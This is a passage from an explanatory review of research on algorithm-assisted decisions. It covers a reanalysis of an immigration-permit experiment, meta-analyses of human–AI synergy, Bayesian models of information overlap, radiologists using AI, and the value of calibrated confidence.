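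They are so high because of the divisor. The usual choice for an experiment like this one is the within-cell mean square, which measures how much people in the same group and condition differ from one another. Here it is 8.33. The reported values instead come from dividing by the interaction mean square, which measures how far the effect of advice differed between experienced and inexperienced people, and which is only about 1.18. That divisor is appropriate when researchers have drawn their conditions at random from a larger set and want to generalise to the whole set. Janssen and colleagues chose their three conditions deliberately. With the usual divisor, the calculation is:

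*F* for experience = 496.67 / 8.33 ≈ 59.6

*F* for the conditions = 101.85 / 8.33 ≈ 12.2

The correction makes *F* much smaller but the evidence stronger, because the within-cell mean square estimates random variation more reliably than the interaction mean square does. It is based on 174 degrees of freedom (independent comparisons) rather than 2. The article reports *p* = 0.011 for the conditions, meaning that differences this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 90 if the conditions had no effect. With the usual divisor, *p* is about 0.00001.

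This test shows only that the three conditions were not all equal. The type and transparency hypotheses also need a direct comparison of rules with machine learning, which the article does not report. The published averages and the within-cell mean square are enough to calculate one:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning against no advice | 4.8 | 1.4 to 8.3 | 0.007 |
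| Business rules against no advice | 8.7 | 5.2 to 12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Business rules against machine learning | 3.8 | 0.4 to 7.3 | 0.03 |

Both kinds of software did better than no advice, by margins that chance would not easily explain. The advantage of rules over machine learning is less certain. Its *p* value of 0.03 is below the customary threshold of 0.05, but making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and after the usual corrections for this the difference is just short of significance. This is weak support for the article's advice that agencies with business rules should be reluctant to replace them with machine learning.

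All of these calculations treat the 180 scores as independent, as if 180 people had each taken part once. But there seem to have been only 60 participants, with three scores each, because the researchers recruited until they had 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants, and they describe participants as receiving cases with no support, with machine learning and with rules. Janssen and colleagues take the high *F* value as a sign that the samples are independent, but the test assumes independence, so *F* cannot show it.

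The overlap probably does not overturn the main result. People who score well in one condition tend to score well in the others, and comparing each person with themselves removes the noise from these differences between people, so a suitable analysis would probably give stronger evidence for the effect of advice. For experience, the overlap exaggerates the evidence, because three scores from one person provide less information about a group than scores from three people. But even if scores in the three conditions were perfectly correlated, *F* for experience would still be about 20, which is highly significant with 60 people.

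A greater concern is that the article doesn't make clear how many cases each participant decided, or whether the cases were the same across conditions. If each participant decided 30 cases in each condition, they made 90 decisions in the reported 20 to 75 minutes. The fastest would have averaged 13 seconds per application, which is hardly enough to read the file, let alone trace a rule. If the 30 cases were the same each time, participants may also have remembered some of their earlier answers.

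### Experience and the detection of errors

Experienced participants did better in every condition, as the experience hypothesis predicts. Their advantage was larger than the effect of either kind of software. They got 25.20 cases right without any advice, while inexperienced participants with business rules got 24.33.

Janssen and colleagues also conclude that experienced people were better at detecting the algorithms' mistakes. But experienced people's advantage was greatest without advice, at 4.0 cases, and fell to about 3.0 with machine learning and 2.9 with rules. If the advantage came from detecting the algorithms' mistakes, it should have been greatest when there were mistakes to detect. The narrowing may be due to chance, because the test for whether advice affected the two groups differently gave a *p* value of 0.868.

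The narrowing could also result from the scale, because the experienced group started closer to the maximum of 30. Comparing the shares of errors eliminated corrects for this. Machine learning eliminated 22 percent of the errors that inexperienced people made alone and 20 percent of those that experienced people made alone. Business rules eliminated 36 and 43 percent, respectively. Rules may have helped experienced people somewhat more, but the groups were small. The simplest explanation is that people who had been through the procedure knew it better, and this helped them about as much with software advice as without it.

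### Limits of the experiment and later research

Several participants gave up because the experiment took too long, and others because they disliked having to choose between granting and refusing. The results therefore describe people patient enough to finish. The experiment also left out contested cases, where explanations may help less. de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, point out that governments often face problems with ambiguous facts and no agreed criteria for solving them, and that algorithms can create distrust in these cases.

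Janssen and colleagues argue that their design gives a good indication of what may happen under time pressure, but they describe no time limit, and some participants took four times as long as others. They also note that they used simplified screens and that a better interface might draw attention to likely mistakes.

The article has at least 48 citations in the Scopus database, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The students' improvement may not carry over to officials. *'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment, and advice used in that way changes few decisions.

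*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with real officials at the Colorado agency that decides claims for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send them follow-up questions. The researchers built language models to suggest topics and draft the questions, which the officials could edit or delete. The software helped officials gather facts but did not recommend a verdict, so the trial does not test the same kind of advice.

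Officials who used the system worked no better or faster than officials who handled the same kind of historical cases without it. Without that comparison, the trial would have looked like a success, because officials rated the system highly and the questions they wrote with its help were substantially better than those in the agency's past files. The system may have reduced the differences between officials, similar to the smaller spread of scores in the immigration experiment.

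## What hundreds of experiments show when pooled

The immigration experiment used one set of cases, two systems and mostly students, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to find out what usually happens. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published two on people working with AI, in 2024 and 2026. In both, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

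### How a meta-analysis works

Experiments report results in different units, such as correct permits or minutes per task, so a meta-analysis first puts them on a common scale. Vaccaro and her co-authors use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual people's scores vary. Hedges' *g* also corrects slightly for small samples.

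In the immigration experiment, machine learning advice raised the average score by 1.45 cases. The standard deviation was about 4.0 without this advice and about 3.0 with it. These combine to about 3.5, so *g* is 1.45/3.5, or 0.41. For business rules, *g* is 0.75. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The size of *g* depends on how much participants' scores vary as well as on how much the advice improves them. If the scores had varied twice as much, the same gain of 1.45 cases would have given a *g* of about 0.21. An agency therefore cannot tell from *g* alone how many wrong decisions the advice would prevent.

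The second step is to average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest method that Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, a measure of the result's uncertainty. Suppose a large experiment finds a *g* of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one finds 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2. Their weights are 100 and 25, and the weighted average is:

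(100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.7) / 125 = 0.30

This method suits experiments that all measure the same effect. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between experiments and adds the variance of those differences to each squared standard error. If that variance is 0.40, as in one of the 2024 analyses, the weights become 2.44 and 2.27, so the small experiment counts almost as much as the large one and the average rises to 0.44.

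### The 2024 benchmark

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with a *g* of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the experiments did not find synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

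Most of this evidence concerns decision support. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Of the 370 effect sizes, 336 came from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number, and the rest came from creation tasks, such as writing text.

| Experiments | Against people alone | Against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
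| All | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Tasks with two possible answers | 0.56 | −0.53 |
| Creation tasks | 0.52 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| AI stronger alone | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Tasks with two possible answers are the most similar to granting or refusing a permit. On these tasks, people using AI outperformed people working alone by about as much as they fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI.

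When the AI outperformed people, participants who made the final decision could have matched it by copying every recommendation. They performed well below it, so they must have overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. This contradicts the weighting premise that people give advice the weight it deserves. The participants still did much better than people without AI.

The comparison with the better performer is slightly biased against the combination, because it picks the better performer after seeing the scores, and those scores partly reflect luck. If a study had 30 people working alone who were on average as good as the AI, this bias would lower *g* by about 0.07. It could explain part of the −0.23, but probably not most of it.

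### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the role of relative strength with two tasks from one study. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, or to name the species of bird in a photograph. Each person judged 30 items. A mock-up AI gave the right answer for 22 of them, or 73 percent, although the researchers told participants it was 90 percent accurate.

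| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. On this view, the bird-watchers knew when to overrule the AI and the review readers did not.

But the figures for people and AI together match a group that saw the AI's advice and, for ten of the 30 items, how often the AI was right on that kind of case. People who saw only the AI's answers did not improve significantly overall on either task. With two similar species of woodpecker, on which the AI was right only one time in five, they did worse than people with no AI, while the group that saw the accuracy figures did not. The bird result is therefore evidence for combining advice with information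 about where the AI is often wrong.

Even with that knowledge, people used the advice on hotel reviews poorly. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, two of five very short ones and one of five with many exclamation marks. Participants averaged 69 percent. Someone who couldn't judge reviews at all could have scored 87 percent by following the AI on the ordinary reviews and doing the opposite on the other ten (19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30).

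A third task, classifying satellite images, fits the pattern less well. People alone were right about 90 percent of the time, far more often than the AI, but adding the AI made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, though, because each group had only about 25 people.

### The 2026 update

The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, study generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new experiments appear. The 26 October 2026 run includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

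People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53 and a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average *g* of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Excluding experiments with unusual results changes the averages to 0.45 and −0.20.

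The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that synergy has become harder to achieve. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and most of the difference disappears without the unusual experiments. Researchers may also be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well, so the 171 effect sizes may not be representative of the rest.

### When the gains are larger

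Both the 2024 and the 2026 analysis found that working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI alone outperformed the people alone. An agency can therefore expect more improvement from software that outperforms its officials, although officials advised by such software will also find it hardest to outperform the software alone.

Malone explains the opposite pattern in synergy by suggesting that stronger performers judge advice better. But people may instead just favor their own answers. This reduces their accuracy only a little if they are better than the AI, but a lot if the AI is better. It could therefore produce the pattern even if strong and weak performers were equally good at spotting wrong advice.

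Dividing the work may help too. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which people and AI had separate subtasks, too few for a firm conclusion:

- In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI, which then produced the assessment. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the therapists and 87 percent for the AI alone.
- In another, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. Together they reached 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people and 75 percent for the AI alone.
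- In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

By 2026 there was enough evidence to link dividing work between people and AI with larger gains over people alone and better results relative to the stronger of the two. In the two successful experiments above, however, the AI produced some or all of the final answers, so they are not decision support as defined here. An immigration service that copied the image experiment would let software decide some applications without an official's involvement, which EU law restricts.

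The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people alone was 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without one. In the 2026 analysis, the gain was significantly larger with an explanation. The 2024 results may have been weak because participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

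Compared with the better performer, *g* was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure differed clearly from zero. It was clearly negative, at −0.31, when people received explanations but no feedback. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. If feedback is the cause, officials who rarely learn whether they decided correctly may do worse with software than the average participant who received feedback.

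In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other participants did, while the 2024 analysis found little difference. The 2026 result is mildly encouraging for agencies, since officials are not crowdworkers, but crowdworkers may also have done different tasks or used different systems. The 2026 analysis tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links it found may be due to chance or to another feature of the same experiments.

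### How widely results vary around the average

In both years, more than 90 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. This percentage, called *I*², does not show how large those differences are. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* recommends the prediction interval for that and explains it with test scores. If a class averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, most students will score between 10 and 90.

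Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) do not give prediction intervals, but their supplement provides enough to calculate them. The average gain over people alone was 0.64, and the true effects had a variance of 0.40, or a standard deviation of 0.63. The effect in a new, similar experiment would therefore usually lie between about −0.6 and 1.9. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would make people's decisions worse in about one in six such experiments.

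Synergy is absent on average, but the same calculation gives it a range from about −2.4 to 1.9, with a positive effect in about 42 percent of cases. This is close to the actual results, in which 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, or 44 percent, were positive.

The average gain over people alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains in both analyses, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. The random-effects method gives small experiments almost as much weight as large ones, so any exaggeration in them would inflate the average. A 2026 statistical check for missing experiments found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't conclusive. Selective publication is less likely to explain the negative results on synergy, because it would probably favour successes.

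### What the 2026 average measures

The 2026 average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it counts a programmer finishing sooner as an improvement. The hypothesis about correct decisions concerns only accuracy, so the 2024 figure of 0.65 for decision tasks is more relevant, even though it comes from studies of older technology.

Using AI agents adds another uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did a second AI. The second AI agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 percent of those about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But because the sample had only 30 papers, these figures could still be wrong for up to about 10 percent of all papers.

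The update also excludes rule-based aids, simple predictive models and mock-ups of AI, so it would leave out both systems in the immigration experiment and the simple risk scores that some judges see. The best pooled evidence here on simple statistical models is still the 2024 analysis, which found a gain of 0.58 over people alone and a loss of 0.59 against whichever of the person or model did better alone. That analysis has no separate figure for business rules, so neither analysis shows whether their advantage in the immigration experiment is typical.

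### Better than the official or better than the software

The accuracy hypothesis does not specify what algorithm-assisted decisions should be compared with. The immigration experiment compared people who had advice with people who had none. By that standard, the pooled results support the hypothesis, even though people with advice did worse than the AI alone. If "the use of algorithms" includes letting software decide by itself, the AI's better performance is also evidence for using algorithms, though not for decision support.

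Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless use synergy as their main measure. They argue that most people expect a person and an algorithm together to do better than either alone, since otherwise they would just use the better one. They accept comparing the combination with people alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

A referee of an early version of the article objected to this emphasis, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee wrote that algorithms may well beat people on average at predicting who will break bail conditions or at reading scans, but that people stay involved because of rare and serious errors. In reply, the researchers added the comparison with people alone and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

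Suppose a town's software decides 95 of 100 applications for dormer windows correctly, but one of its five errors is to approve a roof that will collapse. An official using the software gets 93 right, but all seven errors are refusals of harmless windows. The software alone is more accurate, but the town would sensibly prefer to have the official decide.

This argument works only if officials catch the dangerous errors, which the pooled experiments hardly test. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 analysis had 30 cases. If the AI makes a dangerous error once in a hundred cases, about three-quarters of participants in such a study would never see one.

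In MIT Sloan's article, Vaccaro recommends randomized tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together, since organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. An agency that is free to automate but doesn't test the AI alone might pay officials whose involvement makes its decisions less accurate.

Such a test is also useful to an agency that must keep an official in charge, because it helps show whether the software or officials' use of it needs improving. Suppose advice raises officials' accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. If the software alone is right 81 percent of the time, officials are already getting most of its benefit, and the agency should look for better software. If the software alone is right 95 percent of the time, officials are rejecting a lot of good advice, and the agency would probably gain more by helping them recognise it.

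## Whether the algorithm tells the person something new

An agency that buys more accurate software may see no improvement in its officials' decisions, because the software may be right mainly about cases they already decide correctly. How much the software adds to a person's knowledge depends on what that person already knows, so testing the software alone cannot measure it.

### New information minus misuse

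Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts. The marginal value of the algorithm's information is the improvement an ideal reasoner could get from adding it to what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the real person, with the same advice, falls short of that ideal reasoner. The benefit of advice is the difference between them:

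benefit = marginal value − penalty

In the dormer example, the better software could raise an official's score from 75 to 80 correct decisions out of 100, so its marginal value was 5. The official who followed only half of its recommendations to refuse scored 77.5, so the penalty (80 − 77.5) and the benefit (77.5 − 75) were both 2.5. The weaker software had no marginal value, and trusting it completely lowered the score from 75 to 60, a penalty of 15 and a benefit of −15. For an ideal reasoner the penalty is always zero, which restates the theorem on free information.

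The equation assumes that people deciding alone make perfect use of their own information, so it assigns no value to software reminding an official of an overlooked rule. A test of the novelty premise on real people should count such a reminder as something new.

Software can also be much more useful combined with a person's judgment than on its own. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5 percent probability of disease, because healthy people are so much more numerous. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the probability is 83.1 percent. Doctors who treat only patients who are more likely sick than healthy would therefore never treat on the basis of one source alone, but would treat when both flag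 the patient. By contrast, software that summarises an X-ray an expert has just read may be very accurate and still add almost nothing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Information overlap is the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has. If a permit system uses ten facts about a house and the official's file contains seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. Overlap lowers the marginal value of advice even for an ideal reasoner. For real people it can also raise the penalty, because they may take the advice as independent confirmation of their own view when both rest partly on the same facts. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

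Suppose a doctor considers a disease as likely as not, and a test comes back positive. A positive result is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. Software then reports that the patient probably has the disease, but it relied only on the same test. The report adds no evidence, so the probability is still 80 percent. A doctor who mistakes the report for a second, independent test multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives 16:1, or 94 percent. If the treatment is dangerous enough to require 90 percent confidence, this doctor goes ahead even though one in five such patients does not have the disease.

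Double counting can also reverse a decision when the threshold is 50 percent. If the patient's history divides the odds of disease by eight, the correct odds are 4 to 8, or 33 percent, but a doctor who counts the test twice gets 16 to 8, or 67 percent.

### Low, intermediate and high overlap

To find out when double counting outweighs the new information, Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates an unknown number, such as the severity of an illness. The person and the algorithm each see some of a large set of equally informative clues. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's clues and *s* the precision of the software's clues. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, so it grows with the number of clues. Let λ be the overlap, and let *T* stand for *p* + *h* + *s*. The average squared errors are:

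person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)

algorithm alone: 1 / (*p* + *s*)

advised person who neglects the overlap: 1 / *T* + 2λ*s* / *T*²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it is zero when λ is zero. The table shows who has the smallest error at three levels of overlap that Amin and colleagues plot, with *p* and *h* both equal to 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Advised person is best | Algorithm alone is best |
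|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | *s* below 1.55 | *s* above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | *s* below 0.68 | *s* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *s* above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | *s* below 1 | Never | *s* above 1 |

If the overlap is below one half, more of the algorithm's information is new than repeated, and even a weak algorithm helps. With intermediate overlap, between 0.5 and 0.75 in this example, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse because it adds few new clues and the person counts the shared ones twice. The algorithm helps only once it reaches about two-thirds of the person's precision, and synergy is possible only in a narrow range above that. With high overlap, synergy is impossible, and it is better to rely on either the person or the algorithm alone, whichever is stronger. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap moves closer to 1 as the person's expertise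 grows relative to common knowledge.

The overlap between what the software finds and what the person already knows changes when the software gains access to a new kind of data, or when people start paying attention to different things. Better software that finds more clues in the same records does not necessarily reduce the overlap, because known and new clues increase in about the same proportion. An immigration service might therefore gain more by connecting its software to a register that officials never see than by improving the software's analysis of the form they have already read.

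In the model, the algorithm alone eventually outperforms the advised person at every level of overlap, unless people learn to use advice better. That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that people know exactly how precise the software is but count every shared clue twice. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so the thresholds illustrate the mechanism, but an agency cannot use them to determine whether its own software is above or below them.

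### Radiologists and software with the same X-ray

Radiology is a good place to look for the mechanism, because the radiologist and the software study the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

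- The X-ray alone.
- The X-ray with the AI's predictions, a probability for each condition it could detect.
- The X-ray with the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.
- The X-ray with both.

The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to patient histories. Radiologists read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output before they began. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the average judgment of five chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the history.

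Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. With the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI's advice.

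The main analysis covers two broad findings, opacity in the lungs and abnormality of the heart and central chest. The AI distinguished patients with and without these conditions better than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' own estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4.0 percent.

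The AI's predictions contained information that the radiologists' own estimates lacked. When the researchers statistically combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction, the result was more accurate than the AI alone and than 86 percent of the radiologists. The advice could therefore have made the radiologists more accurate, but their mistakes in using it cancelled the gain.

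### How the radiologists combined the two

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a probability near zero. They did worse when it gave a middling probability, and also when they themselves had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits the data, they multiplied the strength of the AI's evidence by 0.26 and that of their own by 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would use 1 for both. (Strength here means the logarithm of the odds or likelihood ratio.) This error alone cannot explain the harm, because moving too little in the right direction still helps. Second, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which can move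 them in the wrong direction.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. The AI gives a prediction that is six times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's new odds are:

0.25^0.88 × 6^0.26 ≈ 0.47

This is a probability of about 32 percent. But if the AI responded only to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, the estimate should have stayed at 20 percent. It might even need to fall, since a middling prediction about a suspicious-looking image is mildly reassuring. In the data, when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

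The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if someone treated the AI's evidence as independent. The table shows how the radiologists' error, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they saw the AI's prediction.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
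| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002, so the losses almost exactly offset the gains. The evidence for the two errors is less direct than the evidence for the average effect. Agarwal and colleagues could not observe how the radiologists reasoned, so they inferred the errors by comparing how well three models fitted the data, an analysis they had not preregistered.

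Another measure gives a slightly more favourable result. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from the same 227 radiologists but included all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Martin counted a reading as positive if the radiologist's probability exceeded 50 percent. Accuracy was 90.09 percent without the AI and 90.61 percent with it, which means about one error in 20 was eliminated.

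Martin also found that among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more. This fits the premise that advice helps more when it tells people something new, since people who know less have more to learn. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. They may have known better when they needed help, although a correlation cannot establish that.

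Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. This resembles the high-overlap case in the model. However, the AI dates from 2019 and read only the image. Current software may detect more that radiologists miss, which would raise the marginal value of its advice, but radiologists would still have to tell which parts of the advice are new to them.

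### How different the errors must be

A person and an algorithm that use much of the same information tend to make many of the same errors. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured this overlap using 4,800 images with varying amounts of added visual noise. People and neural networks separately named the object in each image, and a statistical model combined their answers and confidence. The correlation in confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and similar to that between two networks. A network's judgment therefore added more new information to a person's than a second person's judgment did.

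Steyvers and colleagues set an unusual standard for complementarity. A person and a network had to do better together than two people and also better than two networks, which is relevant to an agency that could hire a second official instead of buying software. Whether they succeed depends on their skill as well as their correlation. Call the skill of the stronger member 1, the skill of the weaker member *k* and their correlation ρ. Skill here means how far confidence in the right answer exceeds confidence in wrong ones, relative to random noise. The square of the pair's combined skill is:

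(1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally skilled members of the same kind with correlation ρ′, it is 2 / (1 + ρ′). Steyvers and colleagues use correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network and 0.62 between two people. With these values, a network weaker than the person is a better partner than a second person only if it has at least 79 percent of the person's skill. AlexNet, one of their networks, was sometimes below this threshold. If the network is the stronger member, the person needs about 72 percent of its skill to be a better partner than a second network. This threshold is lower because two networks are more alike than two people.

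By the same formula, the combination is never worse than its stronger member alone. But this depends on a statistical model that was fitted to images with known answers to estimate how accurate each source was and how closely the two agreed. The formula also assumes that confidence follows bell curves and that all people are interchangeable. An official who reads a recommendation has no such model, and usually has no record of past agreement to build one from.

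### Why knowing each source's reliability is not enough

That missing record is the subject of an impossibility result. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider yes-or-no decisions under these assumptions:

- Each source gives a calibrated probability, so that among all the cases it rates at 80 percent, the answer is yes in 80 percent.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a decision, with no element of chance.
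- Nothing guarantees that the sources err independently, and the rule cannot draw on data about how their predictions and the outcomes go together.

There is a proof that if a rule for combining two sources does no worse than the less accurate one in every possible setting, it must essentially always follow the same source. Any real combination, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident source, will therefore do worse than both sources in some settings.

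Suppose an official and a computer program each rate 100 dormer plans as either 80 or 40 percent likely to be lawful.

| Official's estimate | Program's estimate | Plans | Lawful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The official and the program are both calibrated. Of the 50 plans that the official rates as 80 percent likely to be lawful, 40 are lawful, and of the 50 rated at 40 percent, 20 are lawful. The same is true of the program's ratings. Either one alone gets 70 of the 100 plans right by granting those rated at 80 percent and refusing those rated at 40. When they disagree, the average estimate is 60 percent and the more confident one is 80 percent, so a rule that uses either figure grants the plan. All 20 plans they disagree on are unlawful, so either rule gets only 60 plans right.

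Someone who knew the table would refuse whenever the official and the program disagreed, and would get 80 right. The information needed for synergy was therefore available, but knowing how reliable the official and the program each were was not enough to work out how to use it. The result does not contradict the theorem on free information, because the theorem assumes an ideal reasoner who knows what each combination of estimates implies.

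Peng and colleagues find one safe exception, which is that one party can always defer to the other when the other is calibrated and completely certain. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A confidence of 95 percent is not enough, because the two may disagree in exactly the cases where that confidence is misplaced. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can also guarantee an improvement if they know that the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, for instance because one overestimates where the other underestimates.

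The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every setting, but it doesn't show how often combinations fail in practice. An agency needs to keep officials' unaided judgments alongside the software's and the correct answers, because it can't tell what a disagreement means without all three.

### When confidence matters more than accuracy

Advice can also contain information about its own reliability. Software that is right two times in three is more useful if people can tell when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 online participants. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched colored dots move across a screen for three seconds and named the most common of four colors. They then saw an AI adviser's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct color.

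The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five simulated advisers. Four were right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.50 means the confidence is useless, and 0.99 means it is an almost perfect guide. The fifth adviser was right only 55 percent of the time, but its confidence was highly informative.

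| Adviser's accuracy | How well confidence separates right from wrong | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Among the equally accurate advisers, more informative confidence raised participants' final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78. The adviser with an accuracy of 0.55 helped its users as much as the best of the others did, although it was no more accurate than the users themselves. This is possible because someone who could tell exactly when this adviser was right would copy it in 55 percent of rounds and answer the other 45 percent alone. If they got 57 percent of those right, their overall accuracy would be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 0.81, and participants came close to that.

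An adviser's confidence can be calibrated without being informative. An adviser that is right 66 percent of the time and always reports 66 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which of its recommendations to follow.

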